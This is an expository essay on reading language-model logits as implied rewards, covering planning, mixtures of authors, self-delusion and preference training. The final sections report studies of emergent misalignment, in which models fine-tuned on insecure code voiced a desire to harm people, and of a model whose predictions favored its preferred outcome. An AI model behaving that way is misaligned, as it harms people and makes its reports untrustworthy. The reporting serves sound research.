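The conversion follows from the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, so it doesn't require an agent that maximizes anything. Suppose the two-token model from earlier came from a scorer with exp(R) equal to 20 for AA, 20 for AB, 9 for BA and 1 for BB. The probability of starting with A is the total for the responses that start with A divided by the total for all responses, or 40/50 = 0.8. In logarithms, the soft values are log 40 = 3.69 after A and log 10 = 2.30 after B. These are also the logits of the first token, and their softmax gives A the same probability of 0.8. For longer texts, summing over the last token and dividing, then repeating this for each earlier token, produces the whole recursion.

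Correct next-token probabilities must therefore sum over every possible continuation. But how much of a logit counts as future value depends on how the score is divided among the tokens, as with the three rewards for this model earlier. With log-probabilities as rewards, the model appears not to look ahead at all. The probability of starting with A is the total probability of the responses that start with A, however the score is divided.

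### Why one direction costs so much more

Converting logits to rewards takes little computation. A Transformer, the standard network for language models, computes the logits at every position of a given response in parallel. Each reward depends only on the logits at two neighboring positions. For a response of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this involves a million logits.

Computing logits from rewards means working backward from the end of the sequence. The soft value before the last token depends on the scores of all possible last tokens, and the value one step earlier depends on the soft values after each possible next token, and so on back to the start. With the same vocabulary and length, this computation covers about 10⁹⁴ sequences.

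When a score can depend on the entire text, every prefix needs its own soft value. If scores depended only on pairs of neighboring tokens, all prefixes of the same length that end in the same token would share a soft value, which would shorten the calculation to about 50 billion operations.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses another shortcut, which works for distributions whose cumulative probability is easy to compute. The cumulative probability is the total probability of all texts up to a given one in alphabetical order. Texts that share a prefix are next to each other in that order, so subtracting two cumulative probabilities gives the probability of the prefix. Dividing the probability of the prefix extended by one token by the probability of the prefix itself gives the next-token probability.

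### Training either kind of model

Next-token training avoids the conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that fitting a sequence scorer and fitting a next-token model to the same texts have the same minimum loss, and that the conversion turns the best solution of one into the best solution of the other. The proof assumes that the scores and logits can be any functions.

Both losses are −log p(y|x), but the scorer's loss contains log Z(x), the log of a sum over all responses. The next-token loss contains only the log-sum-exp at each position of the training text. It doesn't need the sum over all responses because the training texts are samples of how a prefix continues. If 80% of the texts with a certain prefix continue with A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8 after that prefix.

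For a next-token model with imperfect logits q, Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the sequence scorer, in either direction, by

2T × (largest error |q*(s,a) − q(s,a)| for any token after any prefix),

where q* stands for the exact logits and T for the maximum length. With T = 100 and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 2. This is a loose bound. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, limits the divergence at each token to half the squared error, so the total is at most 0.005. Like the bounds for the endogenous reward, both depend on the worst case.

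Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that some Transformer can bring the error below any chosen level. The network's internal vectors have to grow with the vocabulary, and the theorem as they state it sets no limit on the network's total size.

The experiments used sets of sequences small enough to list completely. One set had 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, giving 4,096 sequences, and the other had 4 tokens and length 8, giving 65,536. The scorer was a Transformer that used the whole sequence, and the next-token model was a Transformer that used only earlier tokens. The smaller networks had about 3,600 parameters and the larger ones about 77,000. Both kinds of model approached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. After the researchers removed the arbitrary constant in each state, the next-token logits also approached the logits converted from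 the trained scorer.

The logits did not converge when one sequence had nearly all the probability, although the KL divergence still went to zero. A very rare token's logit can change a lot while barely affecting the distribution, so a model can predict text almost perfectly even if its Q-values for such tokens are very inaccurate.

These experiments confirm the algebra when training covers every sequence with its exact probability. They do not test prefixes missing from the training data, or distributions for which the sum over futures is hard to compute.

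### Easy to score, hard to continue

The conversion proves that next-token probabilities can express lookahead, but not that a network of practical size can compute those probabilities, that training will produce them, or that a network that computes them searches through possible continuations.

Size is an obstacle. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) constructed a distribution over texts. Each text is a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. A program can easily score such a text by substituting the values and checking the result. For a given formula, all correct sets of values are equally likely.

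Suppose the formula is "x₁ is false, or x₂ and x₃ are both true". Five of the eight possible sets of values satisfy it, and x₁ is true in only one of those five. The next token after the formula should therefore be "true" with probability 0.2. With 60 variables, counting this way could mean checking about 10¹⁸ sets of values.

Even knowing whether a next token's probability is above zero can be hard. For any formula F, the formula "x₁ is false, or F is true", where x₁ is a new variable, can always be satisfied by making x₁ false. But x₁ can be true in a solution only if some set of values satisfies F. A model with correct next-token probabilities could therefore decide, for any formula, whether it can be satisfied. This is SAT, an NP-complete problem with no known method that is efficient on all formulas.

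Lin and colleagues assume that no programs of polynomial size solve SAT, which is slightly stronger than the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. They prove that no next-token model can match the distribution if the model's size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text. More data and longer training don't help. Such a model cannot even approximate the nonzero probabilities to within a constant factor, even if the distribution is modified to give every text a nonzero probability.

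This is compatible with the exact conversion, because an unrestricted function can be a table with an entry for every prefix. A large enough network could likewise store the answers for all formulas up to a given length. The theorem therefore shows only that the necessary model size eventually grows faster than any polynomial, not the length at which a particular model will fail.

*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) concludes that a next-token model trained to imitate a sequence scorer may have to be much slower or much larger than the scorer. In reinforcement learning, a reward that checks answers can be simple to compute even when no practical network can represent its soft-optimal policy.

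The order of the text also matters. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a large number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can choose the primes, multiply them, and print the product before the factors. A next-token model has to write the product first and then factor it, which is believed to be intractable for large numbers. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that can insert tokens anywhere avoids this problem by writing the factors and then inserting the product in front of them. The paper's limits on left-to-right generation also apply to models that can sample a token but cannot compute its probability.

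Hidden text can have the same effect as insertion. Lin and colleagues prove that next-token models become much more powerful if they can write hidden text before the visible text, because they can choose a solution first and then write a problem to fit it. This doesn't help when a user supplies the problem. Reasoning before the answer gives the model more computation, but under the same assumption, no polynomial amount of reasoning is enough for every formula.

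### Whether training finds lookahead

Training can also miss a solution that a network can represent. In the star-graph task described earlier, models trained on next-token prediction learned to pick a branch at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced the task in 2024, attributed this to *teacher forcing*, or training the model to predict each token from the true text before it.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) explains the failure in two stages. First, the model quickly learns a shortcut. The branches do not fork, so once the model sees one node in the training text, it can look up the next in the list of connections. After that, only the first step requires looking ahead, and the model has to learn it without any training signal from the later steps.

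Blondel and colleagues reply that the problem is in minimizing the loss, not in the loss itself. A simple calculation supports them. With two branches, guessing gives a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) at the first step, while choosing correctly gives a loss of zero, so the model that looks ahead still has the lowest loss.

Experiments with other tasks and objectives also point to training as the cause. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy on star graphs with two branches. They began to succeed on binary trees, where the revealed nodes do not determine the next one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on star graphs when the network is also trained to predict its next internal state. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves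 Language Modeling* (2025), only models trained on the order of later tokens reached perfect accuracy on the hardest graph, which had five branches of length five.

Cao and Vempala prove a more favorable result about next-token training. If making the model slightly larger would barely reduce its loss, no small program can detect a difference between real text and the model's next k tokens, even though nobody looked for such a program during training. Suppose one did exist, and let d be 1 for continuations that it flags and 0 for the rest. For a suitable constant c, multiplying the probability of each continuation by exp(−cd) and rescaling would lower the next-token loss. This is the rule for exact guided decoding, with −cd in place of the reward divided by β.

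The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for each network size. The required size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on running time grows faster than exponentially, so the theorem does not show that a network can look far ahead in a practical amount of time.

### Lookahead without search

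According to the conference's lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a perfect next-word predictor is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". This is true of the distribution of its responses, but also of a program that prints random coin flips, because printing them one at a time gives the same distribution as choosing the whole sequence beforehand.

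To find out how a network arrives at its probabilities, we have to look inside it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations that start with "an", such as "an accountant". A table of phrase counts could supply that probability without representing the later word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit.

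Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a" over "an", while the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. Switching off internal features for words such as "accountant" made "an" less likely where it was correct, and amplifying them where a model had failed to choose "an" made "an" more likely. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

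Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that models can contain information about the future without using it. In the largest models of three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, though that estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

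Even Gemma's stored rhyme is not evidence of search, since a network could get it by association with the earlier word, without comparing possible lines. The star graph can also be solved without searching among branches, by following the connections backward from the endpoint to the correct first step.

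## Whose values a pretrained model's implied Q-function describes

Rust used bus records to estimate the values of one man, Harold Zurcher. A language model learns from the text of millions of people who wanted different things, so it is unclear whose values its logits would describe.

The theorems about the endogenous reward assume that one soft-optimal expert wrote all the training text, which in effect treats humanity as a single average author. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues instead that a model learns about many authors and infers from the context which kind of author is writing. The values could also belong to the network itself, as a predictor with its own aims, or to nobody.

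### What a mixture of authors values

Suppose author i writes a share w_i of the responses to some prompt, and every author is soft-optimal with α = 1. Author i then writes response y with probability exp(R_i(y) − V_i), where R_i(y) is the author's total reward for the response and V_i is the author's soft value for the prompt. A model that matches the text perfectly gives y the weighted sum of these probabilities. Its implied return is the logarithm of that sum, up to a constant for the prompt:

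log Σ w_i exp(R_i(y) − V_i).

This is a soft maximum of the authors' returns, not an average. A response scores well if one sizable group of authors likes it, even if everyone else dislikes it. The table shows the difference for two authors who answer the same question equally often. Its last column describes a soft-optimal agent whose returns are the average of the two authors' returns.

| Response | Author 1 | Author 2 | Model trained on both | Agent with averaged returns |
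|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| "No" | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| "It depends" | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The agent with averaged returns usually compromises. The model rarely does, because neither author does, so its logits do not describe an average author.

If all the authors prefer one response to another, so does the model. When they disagree, the model's preference depends on how much each has written and how consistently each chooses. Doubling an author's rewards, which represents caring more, makes that author's choices more consistent but doesn't change their share w_i. In a discussion of *the void* (2025), an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, one reader proposed an AI that would simulate a randomly selected person. Another replied that a pretrained model already does this, but only for the people in its training data, whom it represents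 in very unequal proportions.

### Weights that change with the text

The weights also change as the text continues. Suppose author 1 writes 90% of the texts and opens with A 90% of the time and B otherwise, while author 2 writes the other 10% and opens with A 10% of the time and B otherwise. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By Bayes' rule, the weight on author 1 is 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.99 after A and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 after B.

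Suppose both authors choose their second token the same way as their first. Author 1 always values A above B by log 9, or 2.2, and author 2 always values B above A by the same amount. The model's implied preference for A is 1.5 at the start, 2.1 after A, and zero after B. It changes because the first token is evidence about which author is writing.

The model gives AA a probability of 0.73 and each of the other three responses 0.09. Its implied return therefore treats BA and BB as equally good, although each author clearly prefers one of them. As with any full-support policy, some single agent would have these values, but that agent would stop preferring A whenever the text started with B. This would be an odd preference for one person, but it is an ordinary result of uncertainty about which of the two authors is writing.

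Andreas tested this kind of inference with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on the articles and found that 31% of the articles it generated fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify an article's author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first type, the network generated that type's propositions 89% of the time.

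Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. But it can imitate an agent once the context or its internal state points to one. Andreas cites a similar result on real text, from a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was high or low, and fixing that neuron's value controlled whether generated reviews were positive.

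*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea, from a 2022 online essay, that a language model is a simulator of the characters in its text. The paper illustrates this with a game of 20 questions in which the model has to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it. A model without hidden notes only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object. Similarly, the model keeps a range of characters open, which each new token narrows, rather than settling on one at the start. On this account, the characters can appear to have goals, but the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

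In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers also attributes "quasi-desires" to virtual entities that each belong to one conversation's memory, rather than to the model as a whole. A reward read from the logits would then describe the values of whoever is likely to be writing at that point. This fits the finding that a prompt for one professional field changed which responses the endogenous reward scored higher.

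Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the mixture formula with a continuous range of author states, including emotions, beliefs and goals. If a model matches human writers, human text should be about as hard for it to predict as its own. They compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on the next human turn in five collections of conversations. The pretrained models came close to this standard, while the instruction-tuned models could predict their own text very easily but had much more difficulty predicting human text. This supports the claim that pretrained models approximate the distribution of human text. It is weaker evidence that they represent separate authors, because a model could match the average difficulty without representing them.

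### Tokens that nobody chose

Some tokens depend on events rather than on the writer's values, so even a perfect list of authors would not explain them. After "I tossed the coin and it came up", the next word depends on how the coin landed. With α = 1, "heads" and "tails" each get a reward of −0.69, as if the writer were indifferent between them. Suppose people who write about their lottery tickets all wanted to win but report a loss 999 times in 1,000. The implied return of losing is then 6.9 higher than that of winning.

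Conversations have the same problem. When an employer turns down an applicant, the refusal is the employer's action but an event for the applicant. A single reward for the whole transcript combines what one person wanted with what the other had to accept. Text also contains typing errors, which nobody chooses. If a new keyboard doubled the rate of some error, the error's implied return would rise by about 0.69 without any change in what people wanted to write. Andreas notes that real training data also include text from automated processes and text written with no particular intention to communicate.

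These rewards arise because every token counts as an action in the token-level process. The log-sum-exp therefore gives a coin toss the value it would have if the agent could influence the outcome. Maximum causal entropy was designed to avoid this mistake.

This matters for value-guided decoding. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 4 to stories in which the hero wins a fair coin toss and 0 to the others. With β = 1, the exact rule makes the hero win 98% of the time. That may improve a story, but in a forecast the same guidance would greatly overstate the hero's 50% chance of winning.

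Attributing the values to the predictor does not work either, because the soft reading describes a different agent from one that wants to predict well. Next-token training scores the model's whole distribution by the log-probability it gave to the writer's token. An agent that wanted a high score would report 0.5 for each side of a fair coin, whichever side it hoped for. It would also gain nothing from writing predictable text, because the scores come from text that other people have already written. The soft reading instead treats the token itself as the action and rewards likely tokens.

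### Mistaking output for evidence

In the two-author example, a model that writes B raises the weight on author 2 from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the B came from the model's own random draw and not from either author.

Updating the weights is right for writing a document, because it makes BB appear 9% of the time, as in the training text. If the weights stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, BB would appear only 3% of the time, and many texts would switch authors halfway through. The update is wrong when the authors' choices depended on a fact about the world that the model can't observe.

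*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this error self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert, but not told where the prize is, opens each box with probability 0.5. In the records, the opened box always contains the prize, so after opening box 1 the model predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is 0.5.

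The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. An intervention doesn't change the probabilities of the hidden facts, so the model learns about them only from what happens next.

A second example shows that the error can persist despite evidence against it. On a slot machine with five arms, the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model counts its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's, the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, rise by a factor of six. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only three, so even an unsuccessful pull doubles them. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that treated its pulls as evidence ended up pulling mostly a wrong arm in two of the three runs, while the model that treated them as interventions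 found the best arm every time.

In a conversation, the model's tokens are actions and the user's are observations. Suppose a restaurant's chat model makes up the claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu. People who write such a claim have usually seen the menu, so the model continues as if the claim were informed. Q-values read from its logits at that point describe writers who had a reason to make the claim, even though the model made it up.

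Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the observations reveal the hidden facts, for example when the user pastes in the menu. Otherwise, their training method needs an expert who can say what they would have done after each of the model's actions. Recorded text doesn't contain these answers, because it shows only how people continued their own writing. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described training from recordings alone as an open problem.

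### Outplaying the players in the data

Chess is a useful test of mixtures because nearly all the players share a goal, and ratings measure how well they achieve it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the moves in games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels of strength.

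At a sampling temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely continuation, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, making them stronger than every player in their training data. They did not exceed their limits at a temperature of 1, and the model with the limit of 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have chosen the move in any position. The imitator's average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature is a form of sharpening, and here it works like a majority vote. If each player finds the best move only 40% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among six blunders, a low-temperature model always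 plays the best move.

The vote helped most in a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Part of the improvement in rating may come from fewer illegal moves, which low temperatures probably reduce, since a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

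A vote removes only the errors that differ between players, and it amplifies mistakes that most of them share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) likewise concludes that low temperatures remove errors only if the errors are uncorrelated. It adds that a model can combine the knowledge of several specialists if each of them mostly writes about their own specialty. The context then indicates whom to imitate, so the proof's equal-chance assumption no longer holds.

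Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model with the 1500 limit failed because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 may not resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. In common positions, the players' moves did vary less as the limit rose. This explanation remains tentative because there were only three limits and no measure of diversity for the many middlegame positions that occur only once.

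So when authors share a goal but make different mistakes, the option with the highest implied return can serve that goal better than any author's own behavior. When authors have conflicting goals, lowering the temperature only helps the largest group. If author 1 in the yes-or-no example wrote 51% of the answers, a low-temperature model would always say "Yes". The chess results don't show that the network represents winning as a goal, because counting votes for each move would have the same effect.

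### Raters' rewards and authors' habits

Preference training adds another group of people. For a model trained to the optimum with KL weight β, reading the logits with α = β gives the return

r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x),

up to a constant for the prompt. The first term is the reward learned from the raters. The second carries over the authors' mixture, including its lottery results and typing errors. If the raters are evenly split between two replies, the learned rewards are equal and the reference model decides.

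Substituting the mixture for π_ref shows that the trained model is still a mixture. Preference training multiplies each author's response probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to sum to one. Author i's new share of the mixture is proportional to w_i times the average of exp(r/β) over that author's original responses.

Suppose author 1, with a share of 0.9, replies politely 20% of the time, and author 2, with a share of 0.1, does so 90% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for any other, and β = 0.25, author 2's share rises to 0.32. The share approaches 0.33 as β approaches zero, which is also the probability that author 2 wrote a reply known to be polite.

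In this limit, training has the same effect as conditioning on evidence about the author. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a general version of this idea, in which fine-tuning gives more weight to the kinds of author who would have written the training responses. They consider it too strong as a complete account, but argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model learned to simulate in pretraining.

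The exact formula applies to each prompt separately, so a reward for polite replies to one prompt should not affect replies to any other. In practice, fine-tuning on some prompts can change replies to very different ones. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. This broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. That would make sense if the network uses one estimate of the author for many prompts, because writing insecure code is a sign of malice only when nobody has asked for it. These models learned from examples of code, not raters' comparisons, but the same spillover could affect preference training.

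Models' internal representations also provide evidence. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how several models represent different characters and found a direction associated with the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the same direction exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

It is not settled whether one character accounts for everything a trained model does. Marks and colleagues saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less useful for predicting behavior. In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that these characters seemed to be becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable.

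Marks and colleagues also describe a coin-toss test. In the prompt, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a probability puzzle if the coin lands heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The prompt ends during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model behind it usually stayed close to 50%.

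The pretrained model's log-probabilities for "heads" and "tails" therefore reflect the coin's odds, while the trained model's also reflect a preference. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations, all compatible with these log-probabilities. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may affect the words the network predicts for other speakers, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.
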